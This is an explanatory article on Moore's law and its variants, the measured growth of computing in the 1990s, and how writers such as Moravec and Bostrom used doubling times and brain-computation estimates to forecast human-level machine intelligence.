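# Moore's law and the forecast of machine intelligence: the computing growth of the 1990s, the "doubling every two years" argument, and what followed

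## Moore's law, doubling times and the argument built on them

Moore's law is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval. Moore, a chemist who later co-founded Intel, put the interval at one year when he first published the idea in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975. By the 1990s people also used the name for the growth in processor speed and in computing power per dollar, since both had risen along with the component count.

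In the 1990s several writers used the trend in computing power to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. They included the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and a young self-taught theorist, Eliezer Yudkowsky. They usually estimated how much computing a human brain does, looked up how much a computer of the day did, and counted the doublings in between. Readers need to know what Moore claimed, what was doubling, and what else the argument assumes to understand these predictions and the objections to them.

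### Moore's papers of 1965 and 1975

In 1965, when Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, the integrated circuit (one piece of silicon carrying several transistors and other parts) was expensive and bought mostly by the military. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that it would become the cheap way to build electronics. A small chip costs nearly the same to make and package whether it holds five components or fifty, so adding components makes each one cheaper. But past some point, a more crowded chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, and the cost per working component rises again. At any given time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore estimated that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much.

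The number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components by 1975. He was extending a line through five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled that the earliest point was a single transistor from 1959 and the latest a device with about sixty components that Fairchild had not yet put on sale.

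Ten years later, Moore (1975) reported in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had approximately doubled every year, as he had predicted. He split the growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had grown about 20 times in area, and finer lines had made room for about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but yearly doubling over the period comes to about 65,000. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to clever design, which had reduced wasted space on the chip. The newest memory design, the charge-coupled device, left almost no gaps between its elements, so he thought clever design could contribute another factor of four at most. Without that contribution, he wrote, the pace might fall to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

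The 65,000-fold increase was sixteen doublings. Bigger chips and finer lines alone accounted for a factor of 640, or a little over nine doublings, which is one about every 21 months. Moore later explained that he had rounded the share of cleverness up to half of the total for simplicity, which gave him a doubling every two years. He had also expected yearly doubling to continue for five more years because Intel had larger charge-coupled memories on the way. But stray radiation from the packaging corrupted their contents, Intel gave up on them, and the slowdown came at once.

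Mollick (2006), in a history of the law, fitted a curve to the density of memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found a doubling about every 26 months. He argues that Moore's law is a series of different laws, restated as the industry changed, and that their shared name made the record look more continuous than it was. For example, Moore left 1965 to 1968 blank on his 1975 chart because he could find no product near the limit of what was possible. His partner Robert Noyce reprinted the chart in a popular article as though it described chips in general.

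### Eighteen months, and four things that double

Neither paper contains the 18-month doubling time that most people know. "I never said 18 months," Moore told Scientific American in *Gordon E. Moore*, an interview of September 1997, in which he put the pace at the time at about two years. He later told Engineer Live (2005) that the 18-month version, which concerns computing power, probably came from Dave House, a colleague at Intel. He did acknowledge, in Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, that transistor counts had doubled every 18 months for a while.

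House's version is compatible with Moore's. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, performance per transistor needs to rise only 12 percent a year, through faster switching or better design, for the chip's total performance to double every 18 months. Writers go wrong when they combine the interval from one version with the quantity from the other. There are at least four quantities to distinguish.

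Moore measured transistors per chip, and Intel's *Press Kit* still defines the law as a doubling of that number every two years with minimal rise in cost.

House's version describes processor speed, which can rise even when the transistor count doesn't. Mollick's example is Intel's 486 processor, which ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989 and 41 million in 1991 with the same number of transistors.

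Computing per dollar, or price-performance, is the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) first defines Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. In a note, he then proposes redefining it as growth in computing power per dollar, because future gains might come from something other than smaller transistors. Computing per dollar is the natural measure for forecasting when people can afford a machine as powerful as a brain.

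The speed of the largest machine depends on both price-performance and the buyer's budget. Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 trillion operations per second, and mentioned that the US government had ordered a machine twice as fast for $94 million. A buyer who doubles the number of processors doubles the nominal speed without any technical progress. The speed of the largest machine can therefore grow faster than price-performance, but only while budgets grow. An AI researcher also cannot expect to use the fastest machine in the world.

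Mixing these up did little harm in the 1990s, because shrinking transistors moved all four in the same direction. Moore (1997), in *Keynote Transcript*, told an audience of developers: "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." Each new generation of manufacturing cut the smallest features to about 0.7 of their former width. Since 0.7 squared is roughly a half, the same circuit took up about half the silicon, which is what the customer mostly pays for. Electrons had a shorter distance to travel, so the transistors switched faster, and the shorter connections needed less power. But this pattern depended on one way of making chips. If shrinking stopped delivering one of these benefits, the four would no longer improve together, and a forecast would depend on which of them its author had chosen.

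In 1997, Bostrom thought the latest data pointed to a doubling time as short as twelve months, while Moore said two years.

### Units and arithmetic

Writers of the period measured computer speed in MIPS (millions of instructions per second) or ops (operations per second), with 1 MIPS equal to a million ops. Later work mostly uses FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed. A machine that runs at a trillion FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. Comparisons between the older and newer figures are approximate because an instruction is not equivalent to a floating-point operation.

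Doubling ten times multiplies a quantity by 1,024, or about a thousand. Suppose an affordable computer performs a trillion operations per second and the task needs a thousand trillion. Closing the gap takes ten doublings, which take 10, 15 or 20 years depending on whether each lasts 12, 18 or 24 months.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Gain in ten years | Time for a tenfold gain | Time for a thousandfold gain |
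|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2.00 times | about 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 18 months | 1.59 times | about 100 times | 5 years | 15 years |
| 24 months | 1.41 times | 32 times | 6.6 years | 20 years |

If *C* is the power of today's machine, *B* the power required and *D* the doubling time, the wait is *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B*/*C*). Because of the logarithm, errors in *B* have relatively little effect. Correcting a tenfold underestimate of the brain's power delays the predicted date by only three to seven years, and Bostrom used this point to play down the uncertainty in his own estimate. Errors in *D* matter much more because *D* multiplies the whole wait. For the same *B* and *C*, a doubling time of 24 months gives a wait twice as long as one of 12 months.

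Percentages also cause confusion. Mollick describes his 26-month doubling as an improvement of 31 percent a year, which is right only if growth compounds continuously. With annual compounding, doubling in 26 months requires growth of about 38 percent a year, and at 31 percent a year doubling takes nearly 31 months.

### The argument as four premises

Different authors put the case differently, but most versions rest on these claims:

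1. Computing per dollar will keep doubling on a known schedule.
2. The work of a human brain equals some number of operations per second.
3. Soon after a machine of that power becomes affordable, people will be able to make it intelligent.
4. Such machines would transform society.

The claim about computing per dollar is an extrapolation. It has the best evidence of the four, a record of several decades, but the trend may not continue. In 1965 Moore vouched for ten years of growth, and he never vouched for much longer. By 1997 he was warning that the industry was approaching sizes at which the atomic nature of matter would start to have an effect. Bostrom thought the law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, even if the doubling continued. Moore also liked to make fun of extrapolation. Extending a remark in his 1975 paper about the growth of silicon wafers to the year 2000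 gives a wafer 57 inches across, whereas the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches in 2006.

Another difficulty is that the trend was partly a plan. Moore told Scientific American that it had become something of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete. Lécuyer (2020) goes further in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, arguing that Moore designed the law to drive innovation and sell chips, and that he and his associates set up the industry's technology roadmaps to fix its direction and pace. This planning probably made the doubling more dependable in the short run than a mere pattern in old data would have been. But it also made the doubling depend on the industry's research spending, which Moore put at $20 to $30 billion a year. Bostrom conceded that progress could slow once such spending levelled off.

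Nobody can measure the figure for the brain directly, so authors estimate it, for instance by counting the signals that pass between nerve cells, or by comparing a well-understood piece of nervous tissue with a program that does the same job, as Moravec did with the retina. Bostrom's paper alone contains two values a thousandfold apart. By the arithmetic above, that difference is ten doublings, an uncertainty of ten to twenty years.

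What happens after the hardware arrives is a conjecture about software, with no trend to extrapolate. The full forecast is today's date, plus *D* × log<sub>2</sub>(*B*/*C*), plus a delay *L* while researchers work out what to run on the machine. Saying "soon" in the third premise amounts to assuming that *L* is small. Bostrom acknowledged that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware, and he devoted part of his paper to arguing that researchers could get the software by imitating the way brains learn. Moore expected another decade or two of progress in chips but doubted that computing power would lead to intelligence. When Engineer Live asked him in 2005 whether processing power would ever approach that of the human brain, he answered that computers were going in the wrong direction for that, and that real human intelligence would need a completely different approach, starting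 from how the brain works. He thought ordinary computers might well manage a single part of it, such as recognizing language.

The claim about society is a judgement about consequences, and its wording has changed since the 1990s. Researchers now often speak of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Writers in the 1990s did not use the term. They wrote about human-level or human-equivalent machines, the Singularity (Vinge's name for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable), or superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. These terms describe different things. A human-level machine that needs the world's largest supercomputer might do the work of one person at enormous expense, and a system could transform the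 economy while remaining worse than people at many things.

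## How fast computers improved in the 1990s, and why

In 1990 the leading chip for personal computers was Intel's 486, which had gone on sale the year before with 1.2 million transistors and a clock rate of 25 MHz (25 million ticks a second). At the end of 2000 it was the Pentium 4, with 42 million transistors and a clock rate of 1.5 GHz (1.5 billion). Between the two launches the transistor count grew 35-fold, doubling about every 27 months, and the clock rate grew 60-fold, doubling about every 24. Both grew more slowly at first, taking almost three years to double between the 486 and the first Pentium of 1993 (3.1 million transistors, 66 MHz). From then until the Pentium 4, the transistor count doubled about every two years and the clock rate about every 20 months.

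### Speed on real programs

A clock rate measures only how often a processor ticks, and processors differ in how much work they finish per tick. Engineers therefore compare them by timing a fixed set of programs. From 1989 the usual set came from SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation. The set has an integer part, with tasks such as compiling code, and a floating-point part, with tasks such as simulating fluids.

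*Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (Hennessy 2012), the opening chapter of a textbook by Hennessy and David Patterson, plots the score of each year's fastest machine on a scale where the VAX-11/780, a 1978 minicomputer, scores 1. The top score was 24 in 1990, 280 in 1995 and 1,779 in 2000. That is a 74-fold gain in ten years, or 54 percent a year, close to the 52 percent that the chapter gives for the period from the mid-1980s to 2003. Before the mid-1980s, growth had averaged about 25 percent a year.

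Until late in the decade, the fastest machines were workstations and servers with RISC processors, which use a small set of simple instructions that the hardware can execute quickly. In the January 1995 trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, Linley Gwennap compared them with x86 processors, made by Intel and its imitators. He found that the best RISC processors had improved about 55 percent a year since 1986. The best x86 processors were roughly half as fast and had improved about 50 percent a year since the 486. He calculated that if both trends continued, the leading RISC chip of 2000 would be two and a half times as fast as the leading x86 chip.

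Benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of hardware speed. SPEC replaced its test programs several times, so comparing scores over many years requires conversion factors between old and new versions. A score also depends on the compiler, the program that translates source code into the processor's instructions. Gwennap estimated that better compilers added 5 to 10 percent a year to the speed of x86 chips, and noted that Intel had recently raised its ratings by about 12 percent by taking advantage of a change in SPEC's rules.

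### Prices and the largest machines

Computing per dollar is harder to measure because a computer of 1999 is a different product from one of 1990, so economists use quality-adjusted price indexes. One method follows the price of each model from quarter to quarter and adds new models as they appear, so the index changes only when the price of an unchanged product changes. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus 2007) reports annual declines of 15 to 30 percent in early studies of computer prices and 25 to 45 percent in recent ones. Nordhaus's own estimates, which price a computer's performance rather than its components, show markedly faster declines than the official statistics. Prices of microprocessors alone fell about 30 percent a year from 1988 to 1994 and about 63 percent a year from 1994 to 2001.

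A given percentage fall in price produces a larger percentage gain in what a dollar buys. When prices fall 25 percent a year, a dollar buys a third more each year, so its purchasing power doubles in 29 months. It doubles in 14 months when prices fall 45 percent a year, and in just over eight months when they fall 63 percent. In a conference talk, Thompson (2020) estimated that microprocessor performance per dollar grew only 48 percent a year from 1994 to 2004, doubling about every 21 months.

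Part of this gap probably comes from how Intel priced its chips. According to Gwennap, the 486 and the Pentium both started at about $1,000, and Intel then cut the price by about 25 percent in the first year and 55 percent in the second. An index that follows individual chips includes those cuts. But a laboratory that spent $1,000 on the newest chip each time gained speed only as fast as new chips improved, about 50 percent a year. The index therefore measures price changes fairly but is a poor guide to when $1,000 would buy the power of a brain.

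The largest machines improved faster than either. The TOP500, published twice a year since June 1993, ranks supercomputers by their speed on a large linear algebra problem. A Connection Machine CM-5 at Los Alamos led the first list, with 60 billion FLOP/s from 1,024 processors. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, took the lead in June 1997 with 1.07 trillion FLOP/s and was the first machine on the list to pass a trillion. IBM's ASCI White reached 4.9 trillion in November 2000. The top speed doubled about every 14 months between June 1993 and November 2000, and in less than 12 months during the part of that period before ASCI Red took the lead.

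But ASCI Red had 7,264 processors, seven times as many as the CM-5. Speed per processor had risen only about two and a half times in four years, so most of the gain came from using more processors. The US government was paying for such machines to simulate nuclear weapons, which it had stopped testing. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives an even steeper rise, from a billion calculations a second in 1990 to a trillion in the latest supercomputers. But these are round numbers, and a thousandfold rise in seven years would mean a doubling every eight or nine months.

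### What shrinking a transistor does

Most of this growth came from shrinking chip features to about 0.7 of their width, which the industry did again every two or three years. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) calls each round a technology node. Each node brought new manufacturing equipment and halved the area of a circuit. Processing a given area of silicon became about 5.5 percent more expensive each year between 1983 and 1998, but a growing share of the chips worked, so the cost per area of working chips stayed nearly constant. Larger wafers helped hold that cost down by spreading the cost of each processing step over more chips. The cost of a transistor therefore fell by about half with each node, which is 21 percent a year with a node every three years and almost 30 percent a year with a node every two.

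Processors became much faster because transistors became faster as well as cheaper. Robert Dennard, the IBM engineer who invented the DRAM memory chip, and his colleagues published the rule behind this gain in 1974. The rule, known as Dennard scaling, holds that if engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion, the transistor switches faster while the power used per unit of chip area stays the same.

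The rule follows from a formula that Hennessy (2020) gives in his slides, power = frequency × *CV*<sup>2</sup>. *V* is the voltage and *C* the capacitance, the amount of charge that a transistor must take up per volt in order to switch. Suppose that engineers multiply every dimension by 0.7:

- The area falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its former value, so about twice as many transistors fit on the same silicon.
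- The capacitance falls to 0.7. It is proportional to the area (now 0.49) divided by the thickness of the insulating layer (now 0.7).
- The switching delay falls to 0.7, because the charge has less far to travel. The clock can run 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.
- If the voltage also falls to 0.7, power per transistor becomes 1.43 × 0.7 × 0.49 = 0.49. Each transistor uses half the power and takes up half the area, so a square millimetre of chip gets no hotter.

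With the same area and power, the new chip has 2.04 times as many transistors as the old one, each switching 1.43 times as often, so its raw switching capacity is 2.9 times as high. This capacity doubles every 23 months if a new node arrives every three years, and every 16 months if one arrives every two years. The time between nodes therefore had a large effect on how fast computers could improve.

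In practice, chip makers broke one condition of the rule. They kept processors at 5 volts until the mid-1990s because the other parts of a computer ran on 5 volts. In the worked case, a constant voltage leaves power per transistor at 1.43 × 0.7 × 1, or about 1, so twice as many transistors on the same area give off twice the heat. Chip makers then lowered the voltage, but more slowly than they shrank the features. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes the resulting exponential rise in the power that a chip consumed. In the 1990s a better heat sink and a fan were enough to cool the hotter chips, but by the mid-2000s they no longer were.

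### Pipelines, caches and competition

Designers used the extra transistors to make processors faster. In a pipeline, each instruction passes through a series of steps, such as fetching, decoding and executing, and different instructions occupy different steps at the same time, like cars on an assembly line. Splitting the work into more, shorter steps allows a faster clock. Intel's 386 of 1985 had a pipeline of two stages, and a late Pentium 4 of 2004 had more than thirty. Designers also added caches, small fast memories on the chip that hold recently used data, because main memory was speeding up much less than processors. They also built processors that could start several instructions in the same clock tick. The fastest machine of 1998, a server from Digital Equipment, scored 53 percent higher than the best of 1997 on Hennessy's chart, although its clock was slightly slower (575 MHz against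 600).

Hennessy estimates that better chip technology alone would have improved performance by about 35 percent a year, and that by 2003 processors were 7.5 times as fast as this would have made them. Of the ten doublings in performance between 1986 and 2003, about seven came from smaller transistors and circuit design, and the other three came from processor design. Gwennap similarly estimated that manufacturing progress would bring 40 percent a year through faster clocks and larger caches, and that anything above that had to come from new ideas in architecture. Ekman and Warg, in *An In-Depth Look at Computer Performance Growth*, give a smaller role to the transistors themselves. They report that between 1996 and 2004 performance grew 41 percent a year, clock rates 29 percent and the switching speed of the devices only 20 percent. The 20 percent figure leaves out what designers gained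 from having more transistors, so the estimates don't necessarily conflict.

Anyone who forecasts by extending the curve of processor speed assumes that designers will keep inventing new techniques and that transistors will keep shrinking. Many of the techniques used in the 1990s worked by finding instructions in a program that could run at the same time, and an ordinary program contains only a limited number of them.

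Competition kept companies spending on both. Hewlett-Packard held the speed record from 1989 until 1992, when Digital's Alpha took it, and Gwennap's chart of the preceding years shows MIPS, Hewlett-Packard and Sun repeatedly overtaking one another. In personal computers, companies competed on price. Intel had lowered the price of its 386 by only 10 percent a year until Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) began selling a version, after which the price dropped rapidly. Gwennap thought the price of a given chip could keep falling by at most 25 to 30 percent a year in a competitive market, because packaging did not get cheaper as quickly as silicon. The price of the older 80286, which several companies made, had fallen 29 percent a year since 1982.

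### The industry roadmap

A new node requires new lithography machines (which print the circuit pattern on the silicon), materials, factory equipment and design software. These come from different companies, and a supplier that is ready two years before the others has spent its money too soon. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chip makers, sponsored a roadmap to coordinate the suppliers. According to Flamm, the roadmap was meant to bring in new manufacturing technology faster and so help American companies compete. As the supply chain became global, the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

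The interval between nodes, about three years since the 1970s, then fell to about two. Flamm concludes that the coordination apparently worked, and that it raised the pace for more than a decade. Intel's effort to catch up with the memory makers also contributed. Intel had left the memory business in 1985, and its factories had fallen two years behind those of the memory makers by 1989 and three years behind by 1991. It began moving to a new node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and it caught up in 1997.

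This history gives some support to the view, which Moore shared, that the industry partly made its own law come true. A schedule can get a dozen suppliers ready sooner to do something physically possible, though it cannot change what is physically possible.

### Several doubling times from one decade

These records yield doubling times from about one year to almost three.

| Quantity | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
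|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer on the TOP500 | 1993–2000 | 81% | 14 months |
| Best processor score (Hennessy) | 1990–1995 | 63% | 17 months |
| Integer score of Intel desktop chips (Flamm) | 1995–2000 | 58% | 18 months |
| Processor performance per dollar (Thompson) | 1994–2004 | 48% | 21 months |
| Best processor score (Hennessy) | 1995–2000 | 45% | 22 months |
| Clock rate, 486 to Pentium 4 | 1989–2000 | 42% | 24 months |
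| Transistors, 486 to Pentium 4 | 1989–2000 | 36% | 27 months |
| Clock rate (Ekman and Warg) | 1996–2004 | 29% | 33 months |

Some of the spread reflects real differences between the quantities. Performance grew faster than clock rates because processors did more work per clock cycle, and supercomputer performance grew faster than processor performance because governments bought more processors. From the mid-1970s, memory chip makers introduced a new generation every three years with four times the capacity. That is a doubling every 18 months, which Flamm writes became the accepted version of Moore's law. Memory chips are therefore another possible source of the 18-month figure, besides Dave House.

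The remaining differences between growth estimates come from the years they cover. The best processor score more than doubled between 1990 and 1991 but rose only 28 percent between 1998 and 1999. Memory prices fell steeply from late 1995 to mid-1998, after manufacturers had built too many factories, and then hardly moved until late 2000. A trend line fitted to memory prices in 1998 would have included the steep fall but not the flat period that followed. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) averages over the whole twentieth century and finds that performance per constant dollar grew 30 to 35 percent a year, doubling every 28 to 32 months.

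### Was the late-1990s acceleration real?

Moravec thought the doubling time itself was getting shorter. He wrote that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War and every 18 months in the 1980s, and seemed to be doubling every 12 months in the late 1990s. His evidence was a chart of MIPS per $1,000 for 150 computers built since 1900, in which the curve bends upward even on a logarithmic scale. He took this as a hint that the doubling time would shorten further. Bostrom's figure of twelve months dates from the same period. A forecaster who assumed that a temporary burst would last could wrongly halve the estimated wait for a brain-scale machine.

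Part of the acceleration was real and lasting. Technical progress sped up when the industry moved from three-year to two-year nodes. In its roadmaps, the industry first dated this change to 1995 and later to 1998, though Flamm finds the case for the mid-1990s more persuasive. Intel kept to the two-year cycle after the boom ended, until 2014, and its cost per transistor on leading chips fell steadily by about 35 percent a year from 1995 to 2005, with no break around 2001. But this acceleration was much smaller than the one on Moravec's chart. In the worked case above, it shortens the doubling time of raw switching capacity from 23 months to 16. Reaching 12 months by the same means would have required a new node every 18 months.

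Most of the remaining speed-up came from gains that could happen only once, and Intel's rise is the clearest example. By Flamm's figures, the integer scores of Intel's desktop chips grew 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000 and their floating-point scores 64 percent, faster than Gwennap had projected. Over the same period, the best score from any manufacturer grew only 45 percent a year, down from 63 percent in the first half of the decade. Ekman and Warg find the same slowdown, from over 50 percent a year between 1985 and 1996 to 41 percent afterwards. These results are consistent if Intel was catching up. In 1995 its best chips ran at about half the speed of the best RISC processors, and in 2000 the fastest machine on Hennessy's chart was an Intel Pentium III. Closing a twofold gap in five years adds about 15 percent a year to the growth of a company's scores, which is enough to account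 for the difference. Most people bought Intel machines, so computing appeared to them to be speeding up when improvement in the fastest chips had already slowed.

Falling profit margins may have been another such gain. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, used data on Intel's operations and found that its markups on microprocessors shrank substantially, so prices fell faster than costs. A company cannot keep cutting its margin indefinitely, and it is uncertain how much these cuts contributed, because Intel's company-wide margin was fairly stable in the second half of the 1990s.

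Moravec also counted shorter product cycles as part of the quickening pace, reporting that the time to bring a new generation of computers to market had shrunk from two years in the early 1980s to less than nine months. With a shorter cycle, the computers on sale contain newer parts. Cutting 15 months from the delay gives buyers 15 months of extra improvement, a factor of about 1.5 at a two-year doubling time. Growth looks faster while the delay is shrinking, then returns to the underlying rate. Since only nine months of delay remained, further cuts could add little.

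The years after 2000 support this. From late 2000 to late 2004, the scores of Intel's desktop chips grew 33 to 34 percent a year, doubling about every 29 months, and microprocessor prices fell about 40 percent a year, down from 63 percent, even though new nodes were still arriving every two years. This slowdown would have been hard to foresee at the end of 1998. The best processor score had risen 35 percent in 1997, which looked like a slowdown, but 53 percent in 1998, which looked like a return to the old trend.

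## Hans Moravec's comparison of the retina with a computer

A doubling time gives a date only if the forecaster also knows how much computing power the machine needs. Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Since the early 1970s he had worked on robots that see through cameras, so he knew roughly how many instructions a computer needs to do part of a retina's job. In his 1998 paper, he scaled that number up to the size of the whole brain and got 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. He expected a computer costing about $1,000 to reach that speed in the 2020s.

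The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published comments from readers alongside the paper. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether slow computers were what held AI back. Others disputed Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power.

### From the retina to the brain

A human retina has about 100 million nerve cells. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell handles one patch of the image. It signals either a difference in brightness between neighbouring points, which marks an edge, or a change over time, which marks motion. The retina therefore makes about a million detections per image, and Moravec assumed it processes ten images a second.

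Robot vision programs also detect edges and motion, and they use about 100 instructions for each detection. The rest is multiplication:

- One image takes 1 million detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions.
- Ten images a second take 1,000 million instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

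Moravec compared what the retina does with what a program does, so he needed no theory of how a nerve cell works. The commentator Paul Hughes objected that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside each cell, might also compute, which would raise the computing requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that the retina's known output is the detection of edges and motion at a million points ten times a second, and that a 1,000-MIPS computer can produce the same output whatever happens inside the cells. His method would miss something only if the retina also produced output that nobody had noticed.

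Dividing 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons leaves each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec acknowledged that this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. His estimate assumed efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. In his April 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that simulating single neurons would take more computing but no new algorithms, provided that researchers had good models of neurons and a wiring diagram of the brain. Imitating the brain in larger pieces would take less computing but more inventiveness, and he allowed that a very abstract program might even run on existing computers. The figure of 100 million MIPS therefore applies only to programs that imitate the brain at the level of neuron groups.

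Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, also used memory to check his estimate that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. This is weak support, because the one byte is a guess and the ratio of memory to speed reflects what customers find convenient to buy.

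### Checking the scale factor

The factor of 100,000 is harder to defend than the figure for the retina. Moravec described the retina as "less than a centimeter square and a half-millimeter thick." A sheet of that size has a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres, so the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. For a ratio of 100,000, a sheet of that thickness would have to measure about 5.5 millimetres on each side. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) gives different dimensions, a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which make the ratio nearly 50,000 if the patch is round. Moravec called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges."

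Counting neurons gives a much smaller ratio. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 100 billion neurons and the retina 100 million, a ratio of 1,000. In the peer commentary, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg put the brain at 100 billion to a trillion neurons, which makes the ratio 1,000 to 10,000. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. The smaller ratio gives a total of 1 million to 10 million MIPS, so by this count Moravec's estimate is 10 to 100 times too large.

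Moravec answered that volume is a better guide than neuron count. Two small neurons can evolve as easily as one neuron twice the size, and they need the same materials and energy, so he expected evolution to get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He conceded that the retina may be atypical in two ways, neither of which he could measure. It has to be thin and transparent, and sight matters so much for survival that the retina may have evolved to do more computation for its volume than average brain tissue, in which case his figure for the brain is too high. But tissue that doesn't need to be transparent may have evolved better designs, in which case the figure is too low.

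Sandberg also estimated the brain's computing power from the cortex, its outer layer. He took the cortex's 30 billion cells to form columns of about 100 neurons and rounded the number of columns to 100 million. If each column connects to 1 percent of the others, there are 10<sup>14</sup> links. At 100 signals per link per second and one instruction per signal, the total is 10<sup>16</sup> ops, or 10 billion MIPS, which is 100 times Moravec's figure. Without the rounding, the total would be nine times as large, because 30 billion divided by 100 is 300 million and the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns. Moravec objected to counting signals at all. He argued that the brain's structure limits how much useful work each signal does, and that what matters is the result of the computation, "not the fuss in doing it."

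### From operations to dates

Moravec (1998) reports in *Power and Presence*, a preview of a chapter from his book *Robot*, that personal computers passed 100 MIPS in 1997. Reaching his estimate of 100 million MIPS from there requires a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings. The table gives the resulting dates for his estimate and for the alternatives.

| How to scale up to the brain | Power needed (MIPS) | Doublings after 1997 | At 12 months | At 18 months | At 24 months |
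|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron count, ratio 1,000 | 1 million | 13.3 | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| Neuron count, ratio 10,000 | 10 million | 16.6 | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| Volume, ratio 30,000 | 30 million | 18.2 | 2015 | 2024 | 2033 |
| Volume, ratio 100,000 (Moravec) | 100 million | 19.9 | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| Signals between columns (Sandberg) | 10 billion | 26.6 | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

With an 18-month doubling time, the forecast date ranges from 2017 to 2037, depending on the brain estimate used. The date based on Moravec's own estimate varies similarly with the doubling time.

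Moravec believed that computers were doubling in power every year, which would have produced the necessary hardware in 2017. His published forecast allowed more time, with the hardware appearing in the 2020s and reaching home computers before 2030. He expected existing manufacturing techniques to last another decade and to produce chips with over 100,000 MIPS. The remaining thousandfold gain could then arrive by 2030 even if computers doubled in power only every 26 months or so. Some of the extra time was necessary because the personal computers used for AI in the 1990s cost a few thousand dollars, and bringing the price down to $1,000 takes another one or two doublings.

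Moravec knew that engineers were predicting an end to the trend, but he noted that similar predictions had been wrong before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers warned that chips would soon overheat, that their wires would interfere with one another and that radiation would corrupt their memory cells. The industry overcame all of these problems, often with solutions that research laboratories had already had for years. When similar warnings appeared in 1996, Moravec pointed to single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which might succeed the ordinary transistor. These devices exploit the wave behaviour of electrons and work better as they get smaller. But in 1997 researchers had demonstrated them mostly at a few degrees above absolute zero, so he was relying on a technology much less mature than the fixes of the 1970s.

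### Why the machine had to cost $1,000

Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of the brain. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough to match it within ten years. He based his forecast on a much cheaper machine because he thought nobody would use a supercomputer for AI. Supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars, and scientists needed them for physical simulations they could not do any other way. A machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only when it costs less than the person, and he put that point at about $1,000 for the computer.

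The choice between a $20 million machine and a $1,000 one affects the forecast date as much as anything in the biology. The first costs 20,000 times as much as the second, a difference of a little over 14 doublings. Machines at the two prices would therefore reach the same computing power about 14 years apart if computing per dollar doubles every year, and almost 29 years apart if it doubles every two.

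Another commentator, David Villa, thought someone might well pay for the supercomputer. He wrote that physicists spend more than that to test a theory, and that proving machine intelligence possible would be worth as much. A slightly larger investment might also produce a machine smarter than people, which could then help to make cheaper ones. Moravec replied that the real cost would be at least hundreds of millions of dollars, and that no government saw enough promise in AI to pay it. He compared the field with atomic physics before the Second World War, when few people outside it took much interest. He added that computing power grows exponentially with time but only linearly with money, so he preferred to work patiently "towards AI around 2020" rather than campaign for a crash programme that might save a few years.

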